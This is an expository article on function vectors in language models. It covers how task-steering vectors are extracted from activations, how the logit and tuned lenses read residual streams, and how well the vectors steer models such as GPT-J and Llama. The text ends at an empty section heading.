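# Function vectors in language models: whether the directions that steer a task can be read through the unembedding

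## How a language model turns a prompt into a next word

A function vector is a list of numbers that researchers take from inside a language model while it processes examples of a task. When they add the vector to the model's internal state on a different prompt, the model does the same task without examples. Function vectors are a topic in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks.

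In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, many prompts that listed pairs of antonyms and ended with a word whose antonym was missing. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, at layer 12 of 28, and averaged these states into one vector. Then they gave GPT-J a single word with no examples and added the vector at the same layer. The model produced the word's antonym 24.3% of the time, though the prompt contained no instruction to do so. A more refined vector did much better, and it also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym of *x* 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it (counting only words whose antonym it can give after ten examples).

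The function vector carries something like "give the opposite", and a natural guess is that it encodes this instruction in terms of words. The last step of a language model is a fixed operation that turns a vector into a score for every word, and researchers can apply the same operation to any other vector of the same length. Applied to the function vector, it might bring up a list of antonyms. Applied to the model's state halfway through processing a prompt about the word "fast", it might already put "slow" at the top. If either reading worked reliably, researchers could see in words what a model is about to do. Whether they work depends on details of how a model gets from prompt to word.

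### From tokens to scores

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write longer text, a program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. A rare word may take several tokens, so "next word" strictly means "next token". For the same reason, when researchers look for an answer in the model's scores, they often check only the answer's first token.

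The model first converts each token into a vector of fixed length, called its embedding. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) explains in *interpreting GPT* that in the largest GPT-2 this vector has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. Each token position has its own running vector, and every layer adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is just the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far.

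Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads copy information from the residual stream at one position into the stream at another, and they are the only parts of the model that move anything between positions. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one position at a time. An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the residual stream at the last position after layer $\ell$ is

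$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j},$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its $j$-th attention head. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, so 448 in all. Applying the formula again and again gives the state after the last layer $L$ as one long sum, a form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat as central to this kind of research:

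$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}\Big).$$

Each term in the sum depends nonlinearly on the residual stream that its component received. A vector added at layer 12 can therefore affect the output by two routes. It stays in the sum and reaches the end largely unchanged unless a later component cancels it. It also changes the input to every head and MLP in the later layers, and so changes what they add. Todd and colleagues favour the second route when they describe a function vector as triggering a procedure in the model rather than performing the task itself.

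After the last layer come two more operations. The final normalisation rescales the vector, so that its overall size no longer matters much. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, then turns it into one score per token. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

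A token's logit is the dot product of its row in $W_U$ with the normalised final state. The logit is high when that state points in the direction of the token's row.

The unembedding is fitted to predict the next token, so it does not simply reverse the embedding. Elhage and colleagues show why with a model that has no layers. Such a model can only embed a token and immediately unembed it, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A vector may therefore well represent a word the model has just read without showing up as that word when multiplied by $W_U$.

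### Tasks given by example

Training sets a model's weights, and after that they stay as they are. Yet the model can still pick up a task from its prompt. The antonym prompts on a conference poster by Todd and colleagues follow a simple pattern of pairs, and with three examples one would read:

> arrive:depart, small:big, fast:slow, common:

The right continuation is "rare". The prompt never mentions opposites, so the model has to infer the task from the pairs. If the pairs are "amount:cantidad" and "win:ganar" and the last word is "dreams", the same model should give "sueños". Performing a task inferred from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query.

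The examples in a prompt supply more than the rule. Todd and colleagues also ran prompts with shuffled answers, such as "bright:fragile, lost:narrow, fast:", where no rule connects the two halves of a pair. They averaged results over six tasks, using only questions that GPT-J gets right after ten correctly paired examples. The model got 5.5% of these right with no examples and 39.1% with shuffled ones. Some of the benefit must come from what survives the shuffling, presumably the format and the kind of word that belongs after the colon. Knowing that the answer is a capital city brings the model much closer to "Paris", but it is different from knowing that the country was France. A vector averaged over many prompts could carry either kind of information, or both.

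The model computes its next-token scores from the residual stream at the last position, which is the final colon in the example. Information from the earlier pairs can affect those scores only if attention heads carry it to that position. This is why researchers usually collect function vectors at the last token and add them back there too.

### The logit lens

Since the residual stream has the same length at every layer, the model's last two operations can run on any of its intermediate states. nostalgebraist proposed doing exactly that and named the method the logit lens:

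$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens for each layer. When nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 with the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. The next layers gave wrong but sensible guesses, such as "enormous" or "massive" after "GPT-3, an", or "million" after "model with 175". Later readings settled towards the model's actual prediction, often well before the last layer.

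Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give a derivation that makes clear what the lens leaves out. Starting from the state at layer $\ell$, the model's true output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_\ell + \text{everything the later layers add}\big)\Big).$$

The logit lens sets the later additions to zero. It gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

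At the last layer there are no remaining layers. The lens then leaves nothing out, and its reading is the model's own next-token distribution, exactly, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, also note. This follows from the definition and needs no experiment. (It does need the final normalisation. Barez and colleagues write the lens in a shorter form, $W_U h_\ell$, and with that version the match at the last layer is no longer exact.)

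The lens at the last layer gives the same ranking of next tokens as the model itself. If a model ranks "rare" first, the last-layer lens on that run does too, even if the ranking results from a vector someone added at layer 12. So when someone reports that an answer is invisible to the lens at every layer, including the last, the report must describe a run in which the model did not give that answer as its next token, such as one without the added vector.

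There is no such guarantee before the last layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, so no direction in it has a built-in meaning. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that a layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next steps of the computation, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. nostalgebraist argues that the lens works because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, and because training usually favours many small changes over a few large ones. Both tend to keep the same directions in use from layer to layer, though this holds less well in some models.

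The lens had gaps even in GPT-2. In one test, the text repeated a phrase that had ended in "plasma", and the model correctly predicted the word the second time, but the lens showed it only in the very last layers. Earlier layers must have held some record of the word in a form the unembedding did not decode. The lens works less well on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, the top reading in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some words over others. At most layers, its average word probabilities differed from those of the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other. A blank or odd reading from a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the information is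 missing.

### Readings that need training

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is the tuned lens, which puts a trained correction in front of the logit lens at each layer:

$$\mathrm{tuned}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{lens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

They fit the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. Because the target is the model's prediction, whether or not it is correct, the fitting does little to push the correction toward learning the task itself. But Barez and colleagues note that a correction trained to match the final distribution may skip the model's intermediate steps.

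A probe is a small classifier that does not use the unembedding. Researchers train it on labelled activations to recover one piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information, though the model may never use it. A flexible enough probe can also learn the task on its own, so its success may depend little on how the activations are structured.

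Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise labels. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an older language model, to recover parts of speech. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorise. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The scores on the real task are nearly the same, so only the control shows how much of the first probe's success could be memorisation.

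The same check matters for the kinds of task people use with function vectors. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained probes on six models to recover the usual colour of an object. The right colour was among a probe's ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time, compared with 88% to 99% when the answers were shuffled among the objects. There are so few common colours that a probe can list the ten most likely and usually be right without using any information about the object.

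## What a function vector is and how it is extracted

Researchers extract the vectors for steering and reading tests in several ways, and these methods give different vectors for the same model and task. The methods differ in which activations they use, what they subtract from them, and how they insert the vector into a new run. A result about "the function vector for antonyms" therefore applies to one extraction method and may not hold for another.

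### Moving a single state

The simplest method extracts the vector from a single prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, wrote prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and took the hidden state at the final arrow. They proposed that, during in-context learning, the early layers turn the examples into a vector $\theta$ that represents the rule, and the later layers apply the rule to the query without using the examples again.

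An ordinary run cannot test this, because at every layer the arrow can attend to both the query and the examples. Its state may already contain something about "Corn", and the later layers may still be using "Apple → Red". Hendel and colleagues handle the first problem with a dummy query. They run the examples followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and store the state at the arrow after layer $L$, so any query information in it is about "Plum" rather than "Corn". They also tried blocking attention to the query, but that worked poorly. To handle the second problem, they start a new run on "Corn →" alone and overwrite the arrow's state at layer $L$ with the stored one. The new run contains no examples, so the later layers can use only $\theta$ and "Corn".

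Overwriting also deletes any information about "Corn" that the arrow's position had collected in the first $L$ layers. The model can still answer because "Corn" has its own residual stream one position earlier, and attention heads in the later layers can copy from it. $L$ must therefore be late enough that the stored state contains the rule, but early enough that the remaining layers can copy the query and apply the rule to it. Hendel and colleagues chose the $L$ that gave the highest accuracy on questions set aside for tuning. The best layer was a similar intermediate one in LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, although these models differ in depth. With that choice, the procedure kept roughly 80% to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning.

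A vector from one prompt could depend heavily on the examples in that prompt. To check, Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, with different examples and dummy queries each time. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks, and each task formed its own cluster in a two-dimensional plot. This suggests that vectors for the same task vary somewhat but share a common part that an average could isolate.

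### What averaging keeps and what subtraction removes

The first recipe that Todd and colleagues tried, the one behind the 24.3% for antonyms, is such an average. For a task $t$ with a set of prompts $P_t$, they compute the mean state at the last token,

$$\bar h_\ell^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} h_\ell(p),$$

and add it to the state at the same layer of a new run.

A small example with invented numbers shows what this mean contains. Suppose a state has only three numbers. The first depends on the rule, the second on the layout of the prompt and the third on the query word. (In a real model each kind of information is spread over thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.) Three antonym prompts might give the states

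$$(2, 5, 4),\quad (2, 5, 1),\quad (2, 5, 1),$$

whose mean is $(2, 5, 2)$. The differences between the queries have cancelled. Their average has not, and neither has the layout. Averaging keeps everything that the prompts share, whether or not it has anything to do with the rule. That includes the output class, which is the set of possible answers to the task, such as all capitals. More prompts do not help with this. If the part that varies is independent from prompt to prompt, averaging 100 prompts shrinks it to about a tenth of its typical size, but the shared part stays as large as it was.

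Subtraction can remove some of the shared part. A difference of means takes the average state on prompts with examples and subtracts the average state on zero-shot prompts:

$$d_\ell^{\,t} = \bar h_\ell^{\,t} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{zero-shot}}.$$

Say the zero-shot average is $(0, 4, 2)$. The layout number is 4 because a zero-shot prompt still has a query and a colon, but no list of pairs before them. The difference is then $(2, 1, 0)$. Subtraction has removed the average query and most of the layout. The remaining 1 reflects the presence of examples, regardless of the task. What remains depends on the baseline. Subtracting the mean state on prompts with shuffled answers would probably also remove that 1 and much of the output class, since those prompts contain the same kinds of answers in the same layout.

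### Adding and replacing

Adding a vector to a state is different from replacing the state with a vector. For example, a new query might have a zero-shot state of $(0, 4, 3)$, but a state of $(2, 5, 3)$ if examples came before it.

| Operation | Resulting state |
|---|---|
| Replace the state with the mean $(2, 5, 2)$ | $(2, 5, 2)$ |
| Add the mean $(2, 5, 2)$ | $(2, 9, 5)$ |
| Add the difference of means $(2, 1, 0)$ | $(2, 5, 3)$ |

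Replacing the state gets the rule and the layout right but loses the new query's 3. Adding the mean keeps the 3 but counts the layout and the average query twice. Heads and MLPs rescale a state before they use it, so these extra components make the rule a smaller share of their input. Adding the difference gives exactly the state that examples would have produced, but only because the toy example assumes that examples shift every query's state by the same amount, which may not be true in real models.

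Papers sometimes blur the two operations. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, write Hendel's recipe as a subtraction,

$$\theta = h_\ell^{\,\text{with examples}} - h_\ell^{\,\text{zero-shot}},$$

where the second term is the state of the very query they are about to steer. Adding this $\theta$ to that state cancels the second term and leaves the first, so the addition is a replacement in disguise. If the second term is instead an average over many queries, whatever is particular to the new query survives, as in the last row of the table.

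Researchers can also multiply the vector by any factor before adding it, so a vector that has little effect at factor 1 may just be too short. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried factors from 1 to 25 in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and scored each vector by its best result.

### From whole states to a few attention heads

The mean state includes everything the prompts have in common at that position, so Todd and colleagues looked for the parts of it that carry the task. They searched only among attention heads, since no other components move information from the examples to the last position. They used causal mediation analysis, which changes one component at a time and measures the effect on the output.

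They begin with the mean output of each head at the last token, over 100 prompts per task with ten examples each:

$$\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

Next they take prompts with shuffled answers, which they call corrupted and write as $\tilde p$. The model gives the right answer $y$ some probability on such a prompt, usually a lower one. They run the same corrupted prompt again, but this time overwrite the output of a single head with its mean from the good prompts. The change in the probability of $y$ is that head's causal indirect effect:

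$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. If the right antonym has probability 0.10 on the corrupted prompt and 0.16 after the swap, the effect is 0.06. A head that carries only the layout should have little effect, because the corrupted prompt already has the right layout.

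Averaging this number over 25 corrupted prompts for each task, and then averaging the results over all tasks, gives the head's average indirect effect.

For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used the 18 tasks on which ten examples let the model beat a constant guess of the most common answer. No head does much alone. The largest average effect is about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in the much larger Llama 2 70B. They rank the heads by this number and keep the top ten of GPT-J's 448, because on most tasks the benefit of adding more heads levels off around there. For Llama 2 they keep 20 heads in the 7B model and 100 in the 70B one. The function vector is the sum of the chosen heads' mean outputs:

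$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t}.$$

The set of heads $\mathcal A$ is the same for every task, but their mean output differs between tasks. On zero-shot prompts for six tasks, the function vector brings GPT-J to 57.5% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for the mean state.

The method uses the corrupted prompts only to choose which heads go into the sum. It subtracts nothing from those heads' mean outputs, so the means still contain whatever the uncorrupted prompts share, including the output class.

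The ten heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much like induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. But only three of the ten score high on a standard test for induction heads, which uses sequences of repeated random tokens. Those three are in layers 8, 12 and 24, while Todd and colleagues add the whole sum at layer 9, so part of the vector enters the residual stream about fifteen layers earlier than it normally would. They justify this on the grounds that all layers write to the same stream and that swapping adjacent layers had little effect in earlier work, though fifteen layers is a much longer jump. They also tried adding each head's mean output at its own layer. Across the six tasks this worked about as well, though it did worse on English to French and better on past tenses.

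### Newer ways to choose and insert heads

In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors* (June 2026), Pham, Segeler and colleagues revisited both which heads to use and where to insert the vector. Their prompts used an instruction, such as "Find the antonym", followed by a query, instead of examples. Their corrupted prompts replaced the instruction with unrelated text to which the model assigns equal probability. They tested two small Llama models and Qwen3-4B, with 20 heads in each vector.

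Causal mediation is slow because it needs a separate run for every head on every prompt. Pham and colleagues replaced it with layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the model's score for the answer and divides it backwards among the components that produced it. One forward and one backward pass cover all the heads. A head ranks high if much of the score passes through its attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in an instruction to name the country a capital belongs to. This method processed about 1,340 prompts per minute on average, compared with three for causal mediation. It also raised steering accuracy in all three models, by up to 19.4 percentage points.

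Relevance propagation is more accurate than causal mediation only when one set of heads is used for all tasks. When Pham and colleagues picked heads separately for each task, causal mediation did about as well. Averaging over tasks favours heads that help a little everywhere and may miss those that matter mainly for translation or changing capitalisation. With a shared set, only the heads chosen by relevance propagation gave useful results on those tasks. The two methods chose mostly different heads, so high accuracy does not show that a method has found the one set of heads that carries a task.

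Pham and colleagues also tried inserting each head's mean output at its original place, which they called a distributed function vector. This method doesn't require choosing an insertion layer, and it beat the single sum in every model with either way of choosing heads, by up to 15.6 points. They attribute the improvement to each head's output arriving where the model would have produced it. Todd and colleagues found no such general advantage in an earlier test, but they used an older model, only six tasks, and examples instead of instructions. It is unclear which of these differences matters.

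A recipe from September 2026 brings subtraction to the level of single heads. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, first estimate what a head usually writes at a colon in ordinary text. They measure how much attention the head pays on average from a colon to each common token $k$, and call these averages the attention mean field. With $P_k$ for this attention, $c_k$ for the average state of token $k$ and $g$ for the operation by which the head turns a state into what it copies, the head's expected output is

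$$\hat a_{\ell j} = \sum_k P_k\, g(c_k).$$

They then subtract it from the head's mean output on task prompts that end in a colon:

$$r_{\ell j}^{\,t} = \bar a_{\ell j}^{\,t} - \hat a_{\ell j}.$$

The heads with the longest deviation vectors $r$ go into the sum. Choosing them this way takes one run per prompt and no corrupted prompts. Adler and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing ten heads in Gemma-2-2B. For each, they also compared summing the heads' raw mean outputs with summing their deviations. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on 120 held-out queries per task.

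| Task | Mediation heads, raw | Mediation heads, deviation | Mean-field heads, raw | Mean-field heads, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

Neither way of choosing heads is better overall. The two methods share only two or three of their ten heads, and the mean-field heads are usually several layers earlier. Subtracting the baseline helps the mediation heads on five of the six tasks and does not hurt on the sixth, but it never helps the mean-field heads. One possible reason is that the mean-field method already picks heads whose output on the task is far from ordinary, so subtraction removes little. In GPT-J, the two methods shared four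 to seven of their ten heads and reached about the same accuracy on every task.

In GPT-2 small, the deviation vector instead carries the output class without the relation between input and output. On the capitals task, it made the model name a capital city for all 120 queries, but almost never the right one. The raw sum produced no capitals.

### How each example contributes

None of these recipes separates the examples within a prompt. Wang and colleagues did so in May 2026. They use a function vector for a single prompt, $v(p)$, which is the sum of the chosen heads' outputs on that prompt with no averaging. To isolate example $i$, they block attention so that the last token can attend only to that example and the query, and record the resulting vector $v_i(p)$. Then they fit

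$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(p),$$

with the same weights $w_i$ for a whole batch of prompts.

In Gemma-2-2B, the weighted sum closely matches the real vector. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, averaged at least 0.925, and the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance. When Wang and colleagues added the sum to a zero-shot run in place of the real vector, it had most of the same effect. In a first check with 20 examples, on two tasks and two Gemma models, the cosines were between 0.85 and 0.97, and the reconstructed vectors kept at least 82% of the accuracy.

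A head's output is already a weighted sum over positions, but its attention weights depend on the whole prompt, and blocking some examples can change all of them. A single set of $w_i$ therefore need not fit many prompts, so this result is not true by construction. However, in a control where Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild each prompt's vector from the example vectors of *other* prompts for the same task, they often still got a cosine of 0.80 to 0.85. This suggests that much of the fit comes from what all examples of a task have in common, which averaging over prompts also extracts, and the rest comes from the particular examples in the prompt.

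The examples do not count equally. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which some pairs fit two rules. For instance, "let:let" fits both forming the past tense and copying the word, while "make:made" fits only the past tense. In prompts with five examples, of which only the second and fourth were unambiguous, the fitted weights were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01. The two unambiguous examples make up a little over three quarters of the total. When the researchers blocked attention between examples, so that information from earlier examples could not reach later ones, the weights became 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.35, and the last example counted most although it was ambiguous. The block also changed how the heads divided their attention among the examples. In prompts with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 61% of that attention without the block and 32% with it.

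Contact between examples could improve the vector by changing where the heads attend or what they copy. A head sets its attention by comparing a vector from the last position with a "key" vector from each earlier one, then copies a "value" vector from each position in proportion to that attention. Wang and colleagues swapped these two parts separately between runs with and without the block, for 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt arrangement. The change in attention raised steering accuracy by at least five points in 146 combinations, and the change in copied content did so in 56. In 48 of 90 combinations with ordinary tasks, neither change produced a gain that large. So contact between examples matters most when the task is ambiguous, and it works mainly by shifting attention to the examples that resolve the ambiguity.

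### Vectors found by training

Yang and colleagues dispense with examples in the prompt and train the vector directly. They add a vector $\theta$ to the state at a chosen layer of a zero-shot run, leave the model's weights as they are, and use gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta),$$

where $x$ is the query and $y$ the right answer. When an answer has several tokens, they average the log probabilities over them. The training changes only as many numbers as the residual stream has, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Strictly speaking the result is not a function vector, since it does not come from activations on examples, but Yang and colleagues compare it directly with the extracted kind and call it a learned task vector.

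One criticism of extraction is that it depends on how well the model represents the task. Another is that testing heads one at a time ignores how they work together. In Llama-3.1-8B, learned vectors steered better than both Hendel's and Todd's at every layer, averaged over seven datasets, and the gap was widest in the late layers. Learned vectors can also be inserted at other token positions or at several layers at once.

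Training a vector is closer to fine-tuning than to extraction. When Yang and colleagues trained one to classify film reviews as positive or negative, it scored 92.9%, slightly above the 91.6% of LoRA, a common lightweight fine-tuning method that had twice as many trainable parameters. Training optimizes the vector only to make the right answer likely, so the vector may work through a mechanism that the model never uses when it is given examples. Its success shows that one added vector can induce the task, but not that the model computes such a vector from examples.

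## How well function vectors steer

A steering test checks whether adding a vector makes a model do a task it would not otherwise do. The test queries must be new, because the vector could carry the answers to old ones along with the task. The test also needs a baseline run of the same prompts without the vector. A vector that represents the task rather than one prompt layout should also work in text that looks nothing like the prompts it came from.

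The baseline matters because models do some tasks anyway. One of the 18 tasks that Hendel and colleagues used is to name the first letter of a list such as "a,b,c". LLaMA 30B gets this right 96% of the time with no examples, 98% with the inserted vector and 100% with examples. Another task is to turn "go" into "going", where the same three figures are 0%, 76% and 98%. The vector clearly does more for the verbs than for the lists, but whether a score shows this depends on how one calculates it. Write $a_0$ for the accuracy with neither vector nor examples, $a_v$ for the accuracy with the vector and $a_{\text{ex}}$ for the accuracy with examples. Two possible measures are

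$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a_v}{a_{\text{ex}}}, \qquad \text{share of the gain} = \frac{a_v - a_0}{a_{\text{ex}} - a_0}.$$

For the lists, recovery is 98% but the share of the gain is 50%. For the verbs, both are 78%. Papers in this area mostly report recovery or plain accuracy, so a high number is hard to interpret without the baseline.

### Choices that raise the score

Todd and colleagues count only queries that the model gets right after ten examples. This is sensible, because no task vector can be expected to supply the capital of Burkina Faso if GPT-J does not know it. But it makes the score a share of what the model can already do. If a model solves 60 of 100 questions with examples, and the vector solves 30 of those 60, the filtered score is 50%, though the vector may have solved only 30 of the 100. When Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot tests on GPT-J without this filter,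 accuracy fell slightly on a few tasks and hardly changed on the rest. They also left out whole tasks on which ten examples did not help the model much, and the effect of that choice is harder to correct for.

Someone also has to choose the layer, and sometimes the strength, at which to add the vector. Todd and colleagues use one layer for all tasks, about a third of the way through the model, and Hendel and colleagues pick theirs on separate questions. Picking the best setting on the test questions themselves inflates the score. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, chance alone moves the score by about seven points in either direction, and the best of many settings will tend to be a lucky one. (Neighbouring settings give similar answers, so the effect is smaller than it would be for independent tries.)

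Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a right answer. Checking only the first token can give credit for a wrong answer. "San José" and "San Salvador" both start with "San", so a model that outputs "San" for the capital of Costa Rica passes even if it would have gone on to name the capital of El Salvador. This cannot happen with the antonyms in Todd's data, which are all single tokens. For ordinary sentences, Todd and colleagues let the model write several tokens and look for the answer anywhere among them, so "not slow" would pass as an antonym of "fast". The scoring can also reject correct answers. The original word list gave both "difficult" and "complex" as antonyms of "simple", but they kept only one answer for each such word, so a model that gives the other one gets no credit.

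### The first results

Todd and colleagues measured accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. They tested zero-shot prompts and prompts with shuffled answers, and averaged accuracy over the tasks.

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
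| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The zero-shot baseline is easy to beat. A prompt that contains only the word "fast" and a space for the answer doesn't indicate that the task is to give an antonym, so a low score is weak evidence about the model's ability. Prompts with shuffled answers are a harder baseline because they already show the layout and the right kind of answer. In GPT-J, the vector adds about 52 points in both cases. If it mainly affected what kind of word the model produces, we would expect a much smaller gain on the shuffled prompts.

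Results varied widely by task. In another set of zero-shot runs on GPT-J, the vector reached 83.2% on capitals and 70.5% on capitalisation, but 48.2% on antonyms, 47.0% on plurals, 44.7% on French and 19.7% on past tenses. On 34 further tasks, the average was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. Some of these tasks are easier in one respect, because the model only has to pick out an answer that is already in the prompt, such as the first item of a list. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on putting a word's first letter in lower case, naming an athlete's sport, finding synonyms or judging sentiment.

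Hendel and colleagues tested seven models, from Pythia 2.8B to LLaMA 30B. The vector preserved 80% to 90% of in-context accuracy, and this is mostly a real gain, since the models averaged only 10% to 20% with neither vector nor examples. In LLaMA 13B, average accuracy over the 18 tasks was 15% with neither, 79% with the vector and 87% with examples. The tasks on which the vector did poorly differ by model. Pythia 2.8B translated English to Spanish with 26% accuracy with the vector and 76% with examples, while GPT-J converted letters to lower case with 46% accuracy with the vector and 100% with examples. Occasionally the vector did better than the examples it came from, as when GPT-J named the next letter of the alphabet with 100% accuracy with the vector and 86% with examples.

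### Ordinary sentences

Zero-shot prompts share a layout with the prompts that produced the vector. Changing only the layout lowered GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy somewhat, to an average of 40.0% over 20 other layouts. Todd and colleagues also tried ordinary sentences, which don't have that layout. They placed a word in each of five sentence openings, added the antonym vector at the last token and at every token GPT-J then generated, and looked for the antonym in the first five new tokens.

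| Opening | GPT-J | With antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "*x*", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "*x*", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
| When I think of *x*, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| While reading a book, I came across the word "*x*" (and looked it up) | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word *x* can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last row is the most striking because the vector induces the opposite of what would normally complete the sentence. With the vector, GPT-J completed it with "correct" for "erroneous" and "heal" for "injure". The score varied more than for the other openings (a standard deviation of 11 points over five random seeds), but even a low run is far above 2.4%.

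Some tasks score higher in sentences than in bare prompts. The past-tense vector rose from 19.7% on zero-shot prompts to between 49% and 67% in four of the five sentence openings, and the plural vector rose from 47.0% to between 72% and 83% in the same four. The sentences may give the model more context, but the scoring is also looser, since the answer can appear anywhere in five tokens. These two explanations are hard to separate using these results. A stricter scoring rule would have been impractical because the model often writes a quotation mark before the answer.

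The exception is "When I think of *x*, I usually", where the past-tense vector reached 16.1%, the French vector 19.0% and the plural vector 36.0%. This sentence can continue in many ways unrelated to the word's form or translation, so stronger steering may be needed to produce the answer.

The baseline has to come from the same sentence, because the task's answer may be a natural continuation even without the vector. For example, a capital is often a natural way to complete "If you ever travel to *x*, you have to visit", and GPT-J names it 23.2% of the time without the vector. Adding the vector raises this to 70.4%. For Italy, it changes the recommendation from Florence to Rome.

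The French vector sometimes did more than translate one word. When prompted for a synonym of "link", GPT-J gave "lien" and continued in French. Todd and colleagues suggest that the vector captured more than the task in its examples. Another possible explanation is that they added the vector again at every new token, which could keep the model in French even if a single addition would have affected only one word.

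### Vectors against examples

Hendel and colleagues tested the vector against the prompt more directly. They gave a model examples of one task and inserted a vector from a different task that takes the same inputs. The model did the demonstrated task 92% to 96% of the time with the examples alone, but did the vector's task when the conflicting vector was inserted.

| Task in the examples | Task of the vector | Accuracy on the vector's task |
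|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 95% |

The list result is weaker than it looks because the seven models already name the first item 30% to 96% of the time without any examples. Overwriting the state also erases "last item" from it, and that alone might make a model return to this default. A default can't explain the "-ing" forms or the capital letters, which none of the seven models produced without examples.

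The later layers could still have attended to the examples and recovered the demonstrated task, but they mostly did not. This supports the idea that by this depth the model takes the task from the state at the last position. The experiment does not show that adding a vector to that state, without removing the old task information, would also override the demonstrated task. Todd's sentence about synonyms comes closer to testing this, although it states the competing task in words rather than by example.

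### Tests on 36 models

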